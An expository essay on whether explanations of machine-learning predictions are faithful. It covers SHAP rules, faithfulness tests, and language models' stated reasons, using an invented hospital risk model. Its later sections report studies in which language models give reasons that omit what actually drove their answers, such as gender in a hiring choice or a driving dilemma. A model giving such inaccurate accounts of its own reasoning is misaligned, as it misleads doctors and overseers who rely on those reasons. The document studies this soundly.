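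Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP is conditional, but their general-purpose program approximates it by the marginal rule, so a doctor can't tell from the name "SHAP" which rule produced the explanation she is seeing. TreeSHAP, the fast method for decision trees, offers both a marginal version and one that uses the trees' record of how the training data divided among their branches. Kumar and colleagues classify the second version as conditional, but note that it can't credit an input the model never reads, because the trees hold no information about it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases use the marginal version by default, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, published in the same year, describes the conditional rule as the standard one.

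### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal rule is correct and that the conditional rule in Lundberg and Lee's definition was a mistake. In their simplest example, a model's output equals its first input, and the second input always equals the first. When both are 1, the conditional rule gives each input a score of 0.25, although the model ignores the second.

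They say the error comes from confusing observation with intervention. Learning that a patient is a heavy smoker changes what one should expect about her lungs, but typing "heavy smoker" into her record doesn't change any other entry. An explanation of a program describes how the entries affect its output, so the explanation method should set some entries and let the others vary as they normally do. The method doesn't require knowing how smoking, lung disease and prescriptions affect each other in the real world, because only the entries act on the program. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was better than the definition it approximated, and researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately are making it worse.

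This argument fits the sense of "use" in which changing an input changes the output. The conditional rule fits a different purpose, finding out what information an input carries about the prediction. In the example, heavy smokers have an average estimate of 32 percent and everyone else an average of 12. An insurer who had promised not to use smoking history could truthfully say that the model never reads it, yet an estimate of 32 percent would identify every heavy smoker. The marginal score of zero is correct but would not reveal this. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional scores to detect such hidden dependence on a sensitive input, though they note that simpler checks, such as looking at correlations, can also find it.

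Chen and colleagues describe the choice as being "true to the model" or "true to the data", and argue that neither rule is right for every purpose. They tested both rules in two settings. In the first, they trained a model on loan records to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by score and reset up to ten of them, one at a time, to the average applicant's values. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, so marginal scores would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

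That result was close to guaranteed. The model was linear in log-odds, and in a linear model the marginal score is

score = coefficient × (the applicant's value − the average value)

which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the input goes back to its average. Janzing and colleagues also used this quantity as the correct answer in their experiments, so those can't settle the dispute either. The loan experiment does make clear what marginal scores are good for, but a real applicant may not be able to change one input while leaving the others alone.

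The second setting was a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated the response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only some of a group of correlated genes. If it keeps a gene that is only correlated with the one that matters, marginal scores give all the credit to the wrong gene. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores.

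It doesn't matter to a biologist choosing genes to test in the laboratory that a particular fitted model didn't use some of them. But she may not need the conditional rule to find those genes. An elastic net, a related model that shares weight among correlated inputs, gave similar results with marginal scores. Fitting it took seconds, whereas part of the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

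Kumar and colleagues find neither rule satisfactory, since one requires a second model of how the inputs are related and the other depends on cases the original model never learned about. They advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

Chen and colleagues seem right that both numbers can be useful, but that doesn't make both faithful to the model. The 7.5 points for smoking reflect both the model and the patient population. The doctor's screen could accurately display, "Knowing only that this patient is a heavy smoker raises the expected estimate from 17 to 32 percent." Labeling smoking the "top factor" beneath a prediction falsely suggests that the model used the patient's smoking history. The marginal rule is the better default for explaining what the model does with a record, provided that someone checks how much the scores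 depend on impossible records.

### An experiment with correlated inputs

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 blog post by Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England, reports a test of how correlation between inputs affects explanations. (Their views are not necessarily the Bank's.) They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in the first dataset, while in the second most were weakly correlated, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, and a few were more strongly correlated. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise.

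They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They then ranked the inputs with four methods: SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots. Permutation importance shuffles an input's values and measures the loss of accuracy, while a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one input. They compared each ranking with the order of the weights in the formula that had generated the data, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

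The rankings agreed almost perfectly with the formula when the inputs were independent. With correlated inputs, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, an input with one of the three largest weights fell far down the list or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no weight moved up.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that correlation can obscure what drives a model's behaviour. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because it compares the explanations with the formula behind the data, not with what each fitted model uses. Suppose a random forest relies on an input that has no weight in the formula but is correlated with one that does. An explanation that ranks this input highly is faithful to the forest, but the experiment counts it as an error. We should expect such substitutions when inputs are correlated.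 *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two inputs play interchangeable roles in the data, any model that ranks one above the other has an equally accurate counterpart that ranks them in the opposite order. Switching to the conditional rule doesn't help.

The experiment can show that fitting a model and explaining it is an unreliable way to find out what drives an outcome when inputs are correlated, even if the true relationship is a simple sum and there are 50,000 cases to learn from. It can't show how much of the error comes from the models and how much from the explanations. With linear regression, a researcher can separate the two by reading the fitted coefficients directly and comparing them with both the formula and the scores.

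Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping correlated inputs and reporting one score for each group. In the invented hospital, a group containing smoking, lung disease and the prescription scores 15 under either rule, so the disagreement disappears. But the doctor can't learn from the group score which of the three entries the model reads.

### Scores read as facts about the world

Researchers often want to learn about the outcome itself and treat scores as if they described it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business-research papers that had used SHAP or LIME, 109 of them published in leading journals. In 42 percent, the researchers drew conclusions about the world from scores that described a model. Another 15 percent used wording that readers could take that way. Of the papers with clear misuse, 76 percent had appeared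 in leading journals. Typical conclusions were about which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied.

Ragodos and colleagues separate two questions that such conclusions confuse: whether the model describes the data correctly, and whether the explanation describes the model correctly. If a hospital's model ignores smoking because the lung-disease code and the prescription already carry the same information, a faithful explanation gives smoking a score of zero. A researcher who concluded from this score that smoking doesn't affect cancer risk would be misinterpreting a correct description of the model.

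To show what can go wrong, they simulated loan decisions from a known formula and trained a neural network that predicted 86 percent of new cases correctly. They used SHAP to explain the network's prediction for one successful applicant, whom they called John. Credit score had the largest weight in the formula, but SHAP ranked John's record of late payments first. Being married slightly improved an applicant's chances in the formula, but SHAP gave it a negative score.

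A SHAP value depends on both the weight of an input and how far a person is from average on it. John had no late payments, in a population that averaged about twelve, so a high score for this input partly reflects how unusual he is. The explanation is therefore a poor guide to which input has the largest weight, though this doesn't make it wrong. The negative score for marriage, however, is an error. John is married, which puts him above average on an input with a positive weight, so his score should be positive. The error must come from the network or from the estimation of the scores.

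This dependence on the individual may also explain why Ragodos and colleagues found poor agreement with the true effects even when all the inputs were independent, while Cickovic and Serafino found almost perfect agreement. Ragodos and colleagues ranked the inputs separately for each applicant, whereas a ranking across a whole dataset averages out much of the variation between people.

They brought the scores closer to the true effects, for example by dividing each SHAP value by the person's distance from the average or by averaging the explanations of several accurate models, but neither method removed the problem. They recommend using the scores only to suggest hypotheses about the world, which researchers then have to test by other means.

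## Tests of faithfulness and what they measure

Anyone can check an explanation of the three-factor model against its eight rows, but the table for a larger model would be far too long to check. Researchers therefore test explanations on a limited number of altered records. They remove some inputs, run the model again, and compare the change in the output with the change they expected from the explanation.

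### Four tests on the example patient

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two of these tests in 2020 for software that classifies text. Both judge a short list of inputs, such as "smoking history":

comprehensiveness = output with all inputs − output without the listed inputs

sufficiency = output with all inputs − output with only the listed inputs

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction depended on the listed inputs. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the listed inputs alone nearly support the prediction.

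Removing smoking history lowers the example patient's risk from 32 to 2 percent, so its comprehensiveness is 30 points, the highest possible for her. Keeping only smoking history leaves a risk of 5 percent, so its sufficiency is 27 points, close to the worst possible value of 30. The two tests match two of the four readings of "top factor: smoking history". Comprehensiveness tests whether her risk would be low without smoking history, and sufficiency tests whether smoking history alone would make it high. In the model where any one condition adds the 27 points, smoking history instead has a comprehensiveness of 3 points and a perfect sufficiency of 0.

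A list of all three conditions gets the best possible result on both tests, but so does a list of every input to any model. The length of the list therefore matters. DeYoung and colleagues averaged their results over lists ranging from the top 1 percent of words to the top 50 percent.

The other two tests evaluate the scores themselves. For faithfulness correlation, the tester removes many equal-sized sets of inputs and correlates the fall in the output with the total score of the removed inputs. Removing one input at a time from the example patient's record lowers the predicted risk by 30, 27 and 27 points. The Shapley values are 12, 9 and 9, which is 18 points less each time, so the correlation is 1. Scores of 100, 0 and 0 would also give a correlation of 1, because shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't change it.

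Infidelity does take size into account. The tester adds up the scores of the removed inputs, subtracts the actual fall in the output, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all the removals. Zero is a perfect result. With three inputs there are seven possible removals:

| Removed from the record | Actual fall | Predicted by Shapley values | Predicted by occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
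| smoking | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| age | 27 | 9 | 27 |
| lung disease | 27 | 9 | 27 |
| smoking, age | 30 | 21 | 57 |
| smoking, lung disease | 30 | 21 | 57 |
| age, lung disease | 27 | 18 | 54 |
| all three | 30 | 30 | 84 |

The infidelity is about 174 for the Shapley values and 729 for the occlusion scores. The square roots give typical errors of 13 and 27 percentage points. On the additive twin, the same Shapley values of 12, 9 and 9 have an infidelity of 0.

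On the three-factor model, even the best possible scores (16.5 for smoking history and 13.5 for each of the other two factors) have an infidelity of 104. A high infidelity can therefore mean either that a method calculated its scores badly or that no set of separate scores fits the model.

The result also depends on which removals the tester includes. If she removes only one input at a time, the occlusion scores have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 324, which reverses the ranking of the two methods.

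### Three tests with three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank a different explanation of the same prediction as best. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no inputs and an output of 20 when all four are present. Removing only the first input lowers the output by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. They compare three explanations, calculating sufficiency and comprehensiveness from each explanation's two highest-scoring inputs and infidelity from removing one input at a time.

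| Scores for the four inputs | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each input individually, so its infidelity is 0, but its top two inputs support only 1 of the 20 points by themselves. The third explanation gets the effect of every individual removal wrong, yet removing its top two inputs together lowers the output by 19 points. Removing either one alone lowers it by almost nothing, because the other partly makes up for the loss. The model is ordinary in that adding an input never lowers its output.

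Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests do not all measure the same quantity. They rewrite eight published tests in a common form that specifies which altered cases to examine, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. Written this way, the tests check different claims that a list of scores can be used to make. A developer whose tests disagree should therefore start by deciding what the explanation tells its reader, rather than by averaging the results or looking for agreement.

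The example patient's results support this view. The 30 points for comprehensiveness and the 27 for sufficiency are both exact, so more careful measurement would not bring them closer together. Shanklin and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues that applied reliability checks from psychology to tests of image explanations and found that the tests did not measure the same notion of faithfulness.

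Two testers who agree on what an explanation means can still get different results because they remove inputs in different ways.

### Records unlike any in the training data

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out, or a sentence with most of its words deleted, is unlike the inputs a model is normally trained on. If the output changes, the missing information may have mattered, or the model may handle unusual inputs badly.

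Risk models can have the same problem. In the invented hospital where a lung-disease code and a nicotine prescription together always mean heavy smoking, two versions of the model give identical estimates for every possible patient, but only one uses the smoking entry. For a heavy smoker, smoking history has a comprehensiveness of 30 in that version and 0 in the other. The whole difference comes from a record that no real patient has, so it shows little about how either version treats complete records.

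In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", because deleting inputs can produce cases unlike any the model was trained on. The researcher uses an explanation method to score the inputs in every case in the dataset, deletes the highest-scoring ones from each, and trains a new model on what is left. This makes incomplete cases familiar to the new model. If it is much less accurate than the original, the deleted inputs must have carried important information. By this standard, many popular explanation methods did no better than choosing inputs at random.

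Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute much of that result to the test itself. To do well on ROAR, an explanation must find all the information relevant to the task, but a model may use only some of it. Retraining also discards the model that the explanation describes. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, similarly argues that ROAR indicates which inputs matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular model uses.

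Suppose the hospital runs the version that uses the smoking entry, and an explanation correctly names smoking history for every patient. A researcher deletes the entry from all the records and retrains the model. The new model can produce the same estimates from the code and the prescription, so its accuracy doesn't fall, and ROAR gives the explanation a poor score even though it was correct.

Cai and colleagues also identify a problem with negative scores. For example, a program that distinguishes asthma from pneumonia might treat wheezing as evidence for asthma. ROAR deletes wheezing from the asthma patients' records, where it has a high score, but leaves it in the pneumonia patients' records, where its score is negative. Every record that still mentions wheezing then belongs to a pneumonia patient, which gives the retrained model a new clue. The explanation was right about wheezing, but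 the retrained model's success counts against the explanation.

### Keeping the top inputs instead of removing them

Cai and colleagues' main remedy is to reverse ROAR by keeping the highest-scoring inputs, deleting the rest, and retraining. A good explanation is then one that preserves accuracy. The researchers compared the two procedures on three small image datasets, removing 90 percent of each image. Under ROAR, integrated gradients and two simpler gradient methods all did worse than random deletion. When the researchers kept the top inputs, integrated gradients consistently performed best.

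However, full retraining still discards the original model. In the hospital example, keeping only the smoking entry and retraining would give the same result whether or not the original model used that entry. Cai and colleagues therefore also tried adjusting only the last layer of the original network, which keeps the test closer to the model being explained. This is also about 100 times faster than full retraining when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds.

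Cai and colleagues' evidence for the new tests is partly circular. They expected integrated gradients to perform best for theoretical reasons, and they treat that result as a sign that the tests work. The tests also replace deleted pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses. The researchers consider this match necessary for a fair test, but it may give integrated gradients an advantage.

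The new tests can produce unfavorable results. On a larger image classifier that uses a type of network called a transformer, integrated gradients did no better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that interactions between inputs may be one cause. For example, suppose a model's output is (x₁ − x₂)². When both inputs rise from 0 to 1 together, the output stays at 0, so integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of 0, even though changing either one alone would raise the output to 1. Shapley values have the same problem, because each input gets a credit of 1 when it is added first and −1 when it is added second, which average to 0.

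Retraining tests can also favour an explanation because of the shape of the region it highlights. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs in two ways, neither of which used any information about the model. A retrained classifier got 71 percent of the images right when the deleted half was scattered random pixels, but only 28 percent when it was a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so when the gaps are scattered, the remaining pixels still show most of what was deleted.

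Song and colleagues then smoothed the explanations produced by existing methods. Smoothing cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the explanation's scores. Yet one type of smoothing improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. A better ROAR result therefore does not by itself show that an explanation contains more information about the model. Hospital records have no neighbouring pixels to blur, so this weakness may matter less for risk models than the problem of correlated inputs.

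### Different replacements for a removed input

Other researchers keep the original model and change what replaces the removed inputs. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) redraw the missing part of an image with a diffusion model, which generates realistic images. They report that this significantly changes judgments about explanations, and they consider the new judgments more reliable.

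Realistic replacements can restore the information that the tester meant to remove. In the invented hospital, a program would infer a heavy smoker's missing smoking history from the code and the prescription and put the same value back. Comprehensiveness would then be 0 for both versions of the model, even the one that reads the entry.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, worry about such leftover information and use deliberately harmful replacements instead. They make many small changes to a copy of the input, chosen to increase the model's error. They then copy the altered values back into the original, starting with either the inputs that the explanation ranks highest or those it ranks lowest. If the ranking is faithful, starting with the highest-ranked inputs should increase the error more.

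The example patient illustrates such a comparison with ordinary removal. Deleting smoking history, then age, then lung disease lowers her risk from 32 to 2 percent at the first step, and the later steps don't change it. In the opposite order, her risk is 5 percent after the first and second steps and 2 percent after the third. The small gap of 3 points between the two orders correctly reflects how little smoking history differs from age and lung disease.

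Hsieh and colleagues compared their replacements with zeros and with values estimated from neighbouring data, using images, sound recordings and brain-wave recordings. In all six groups of results, their replacements favoured a different explanation method than either alternative did, so the way a tester removes inputs can determine which method scores best.

To find out which replacements to trust, they ranked inputs at random. A random ranking should do equal damage in both orders, and AIM generally came closer to this than the other replacements did. AIM also ranked the explanation methods most consistently across the two orders in 30 of 48 settings, though Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't rule out bias. In all five groups of sound and brain-wave tests, AIM ranked a variant of the plain or smoothed gradient first, possibly because the harmful copy is itself built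 by following gradients. AIM measures how sensitive the model is to small, adversarial changes in an input, which is different from how much the model depends on that input being present.

### Comparison with random explanations

Naming smoking history gives a comprehensiveness of 30 points, but naming one of the three conditions at random would give 28 on average, so the explanation is only slightly better than guessing. Without this random baseline, a tester can mistake a high score for evidence of a good explanation when the model's output would fall sharply whichever condition was removed.

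*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) builds this comparison into a test for language models. The test keeps the 20 percent of words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much of the original prediction remains. It repeats this with 50 random sets of words of the same size and reports how often the explanation does better. Guessing would achieve a win rate of 50 percent.

They ran the test in two ways, either deleting the remaining words or replacing them with words from other texts. The results differed most for the language model Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Explanations based on the model's attention weights, which control how it combines information from different words, won 86.4 percent of comparisons with deletion but only 42.6 percent with replacement, which is worse than chance.

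This gap of 44 percentage points was unusually large. Across 21 combinations of model and task with short texts, the median gap for attention-based explanations was 1.7 points. Deletion usually gave the higher result on these tasks, but for most models it gave the lower result on long film reviews. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty.

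They also found win rates below 50 percent in 18 of 56 English settings with deletion, and called these explanations "anti-faithful". The term is too strong for most of them, since 16 of the 18 win rates lie between 40 and 50 percent. In a separate comparison on three models, they found almost no correlation between an explanation's win rate and its plausibility, measured by its overlap with the words that people had marked as important.

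### Training on incomplete inputs

A developer who controls the training can include inputs with words removed from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model from Guide Labs that learned by filling in hidden words. A special mask marked each hidden position, and the share of hidden words varied at random. The model therefore learned to treat the mask as a position with no information, so a tester can use it to remove a word without creating an unfamiliar kind of input.

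Madsen and colleagues require a faithful explanation's scores to predict the effects of changes to the input within a stated tolerance. They also require those changes to be of a kind that training covered. Masking inputs during training helps with the second requirement but doesn't guarantee the first. A model that handles missing entries perfectly could still contain a three-way interaction whose effects no list of separate scores can predict.

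The paper calculates its scores using integrated gradients along a line from the mask to the actual word. Training covers only the ends of this line, because it presents either a word or a mask, never a mixture of the two, although the paper describes the whole line as familiar to the model.

A hospital could train a risk model in a similar way, by blanking random entries in patients' records so that the model learns to make the best estimate from whatever remains. If a heavy smoker's smoking entry were blank, the model could still infer a high risk from the code and the prescription. The model would have seen blank entries in training, but correlated inputs would still make it hard to tell which entry it relies on when all of them are present. The approach also doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

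### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by deciding the right answer in advance. In a planted-signal test, they add a clue to the data, train a model, and check whether explanations identify it. For example, they might print a small mark on every X-ray from a patient with pneumonia. The weakness is that the model may not use the clue. If it learned to recognise pneumonia from the lungs and ignored the mark, a faithful explanation would fail the test. The Bank of England researchers' experiment with correlated inputs had the same weakness.

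A different kind of test changes the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculated the explanations. Some methods still produced nearly the same explanations, so those explanations could not have depended much on what the model had learned.

Such a test can detect a fake explanation that comprehensiveness misses. A program that always printed "top factor: smoking history" would get the full 30 points for the example patient without using the model. But if someone changed the formula to 2 + 3A + 27·S·A·C, age would become the top factor, and the program would still print "smoking history".

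Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a program that printed random scores would also give different answers after the change. Hsieh and colleagues classify such checks as tests of robustness, separate from faithfulness. A method that passes on ordinary models may still fail on one that a developer built to mislead it.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that were sums of separate terms, some with one input and some with several, so they could get each term's true contribution directly from the model. They generated 2,000 formulas of this form and also trained such models on real data about house prices, reoffending, credit and handwritten digits.

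Error here is cosine distance, where 0 means the contributions are in the right proportions and 1 means there is no relation. SHAP's average error was between 0.000 and 0.003 for the six models of house prices, reoffending and credit, and 0.049 for the digits. LIME's error ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the artificial formulas, every method got worse as the numbers of inputs, interactions and inputs per interaction grew. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the harder formulas, which made its average look better than it should have.

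They also tested whether explanations that estimate the model's output more accurately are more faithful. An explanation's estimate is the sum of its contributions. Across the real datasets, the rank correlation between this accuracy and faithfulness ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, so accuracy was a good guide to faithfulness for some models and a poor one for others.

SHAP's success needs careful interpretation because, when several inputs interact through a shared term, Carmichael and Scheirer add up the inputs' scores before comparing them with the truth. Exact Shapley values under the marginal rule would always pass this test, because the axioms guarantee that the total for each group of connected inputs is correct. SHAP's remaining errors therefore probably come from estimating the values, which is harder when there are many interactions.

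A method can pass and still divide the credit within a group misleadingly. In the three-factor model, smoking history, age and lung disease belong to one group, and their true total is 30 points. Scores of 12, 9 and 9 would pass, but so would 0, 15 and 15, which give smoking history no credit.

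## When a language model states the reasons for a risk estimate

A doctor can also paste a patient's record into a language model and ask how high the risk is and why. The reply might be, "High risk. Smoking history is the main factor." This looks like the line on the hospital's screen, but the language model produced it differently, by generating text piece by piece.

A Shapley value of 12 points for smoking history is calculated from the risk model's outputs by a formula, and anyone who can run the model can recalculate it. The reason a language model states for its estimate is more generated text, and no formula ties it to the computation behind the estimate. Medical writing links smoking with lung cancer so often that the language model might generate the same reason even if the smoking entry had no effect on its estimate.

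McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, describe the answer and the explanation as two outputs that depend on the same question, instructions, model and chance, but not necessarily in the same way. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a language model generates its explanation without access to information about how it made the prediction, and asking for an explanation can change the prediction. If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the answer because they become part of the text from which the model generates it. Facts in the record that the reasons leave out can also influence the answer.

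None of this makes the sentence false. To find out whether it is true, someone has to compare it with the model's behaviour.

### Changing one fact about the patient

The counterfactual test does this with an altered copy of the record:

1. Give the language model the patient's record and ask for an answer with reasons.
2. Change one fact, such as the smoking history, and leave the rest of the record alone.
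3. Show a reader the original record, the answer, the reasons and the altered record, and ask what the model will answer now.
4. Give the model the altered record and compare its new answer with the reader's prediction.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the simpler criterion that an explanation should mention a fact if and only if the fact influences the answer. An explanation can fail by omitting a fact that influenced the answer or by citing one that didn't.

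Suppose one language model gives the same answers as the three-factor model, and another gives the same answers as the additive twin. "High" means a risk above 10 percent. Both language models call the example patient's risk high and name smoking history as the main factor. A reader might reasonably expect the answer to change if the patient had no smoking history, but to stay the same if either of the other conditions were absent.

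| Condition removed | Reader's expectation | Three-factor model | Additive twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoking history | low | low (2%) | high (20%) |
| age | high | low (5%) | high (23%) |
| lung disease | high | low (5%) | high (23%) |

With the explanation, the reader is right once about the first model and twice about the second, even though the claim about smoking is misleading for the second. Without it, a reader might expect "high" every time, and would be right zero times about the first model and three times about the second. The explanation therefore helps with the first model and hurts with the second, so a fair test has to compare readers' accuracy with and without it.

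### Stated reasons that help prediction

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) reports such a test on 18 language models. In its opening example, two patients' records differ only in age, and the model gives them different answers about heart disease, so a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. The full test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Outside the moral dilemmas, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, and both came from real data, which avoids impossible cases.

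Five language models played the reader, four of which were also among the 18 being tested. Each predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, once with the explanation of the first answer and once without it. The main result is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without)

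For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.05 percent. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or a normalized gain of about 35 percent. All 18 models improved, with normalized gains from 11 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 percent for a small Gemma 3 model. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

This is evidence in favour of stated reasons, though any sensible explanation might have helped the readers. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. They interpret this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

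Models' own explanations have a consistent but small advantage over explanations borrowed from other models. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with borrowed ones. Because almost nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanations came from models with no access to the computation behind the answer, most of it doesn't require self-knowledge.

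The explanations also left out much of what a reader would need to predict the model's answers. For the largest Qwen 3 model tested, they produced a gain of 35.6 percent, while a reader who knew the model's most likely answer to every case would have achieved 77.8 percent. Even that reader would have made some wrong predictions, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

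In roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "egregiously" unfaithful. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict, since the definition includes cases where all five readers would have been wrong without the explanation too.

GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, although the same principle favored continuing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

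The average gain was 6 percent on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8 percent on diabetes. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model's average result applies to lung cancer, which the study didn't include.

### From planted biases to newer models

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations omit the influence of stereotypes. They asked the models ambiguous questions about pairs of people and added weak evidence that could make either person a plausible choice. The models sometimes chose according to a stereotype but cited the weak evidence in their explanations.

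Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) report in *Walk the Talk?* that, over 100 trials, GPT-3.5 preferred a woman to a man for a nursing job 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman 70 percent of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

Planted biases like these affect newer models' answers less and less, according to Mayne and colleagues, so these tests catch fewer failures. This doesn't show that the explanations have become more faithful, because leaving out a bias is misleading only if the bias affected the answer. In Mayne and colleagues' income data, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more common. But the self-driving car example shows that gender can still affect an answer without appearing in the stated reasons, even in models from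 late 2025.

### Testing concepts in medical questions

Matton and colleagues test the effect of concepts, which are pieces of information such as "the patient's vital signs" that can take up several words or sentences. They use concepts because a medical case written in ordinary prose has no separate fields to change. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question with one concept removed at a time. The model under test then answered every version 50 times. A concept's effect is how much removing it changes the distribution of answers.

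GPT-4o also judged how often the explanations presented each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the concepts' effects. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects and 0 if the rates and effects have no linear relation.

On 30 questions from US medical licensing exams, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores are very uncertain because there were so few questions. The 90 percent interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59.

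One question concerned a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental status on arrival, "alert and oriented", had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but none of the explanations mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor who relied on the explanations would have checked her vital signs instead of her mental status.

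Models can also score well on this test. All three scored 0.95 on five questions from a different dataset, where the text clearly settled the answer.

However, each score depends on GPT-4o's judgement at several steps, and Matton and colleagues document its mistakes. In one case it listed a patient's symptoms and his reason for coming to hospital as two concepts, although both were the same chest pain. In another it deleted the ultrasound finding of an adnexal mass but left in a question about "this adnexal mass". When GPT-4o was the model under test, it also judged its own explanations.

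Changing one concept at a time can also create impossible patients. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer records, it produced a record of a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

McMillan and colleagues applied the same test to GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama 3 models, using 20 medical questions. Without worked examples in the instructions, the models scored between 0.17 and 0.29, and all three intervals included zero. They conclude that how one asks for an explanation strongly affects its faithfulness. For instance, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 0.17 to 0.06 when it explained its answer afterwards, but the intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance.

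Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. They deleted each concept that a model had cited and checked whether the model's answer changed. It changed for only 23.3 percent of the concepts. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2 percent) than for incorrect ones (39.8 percent), which they take as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them.

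The test itself may explain this result. Deleting one concept at a time, like occlusion, misses findings that can stand in for each other, and clear cases with correct answers probably contain more such findings. Bolla and colleagues also found that models scored higher on questions they answered less consistently. Noise could partly explain this, because a model that often changes its answer when asked the same question again will also change it after some deletions that had no effect.

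### Checking one stated top factor

A doctor can run a small version of these tests on her own patient's record. She submits the record many times with the smoking history and many times without it, asking the same question each time. If the share of "high" answers falls from 90 to 20 percent, the model's answer for this patient depends on the smoking entry. To find out whether smoking is the *main* factor, she also has to remove age and lung disease, separately and together.

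The results don't show what happens inside the language model, and they may change with the wording of the question. But they are better evidence than the model's average faithfulness score, because the doctor can't use an average to determine whether this particular sentence is misleading.

### Scoring features inside a language model

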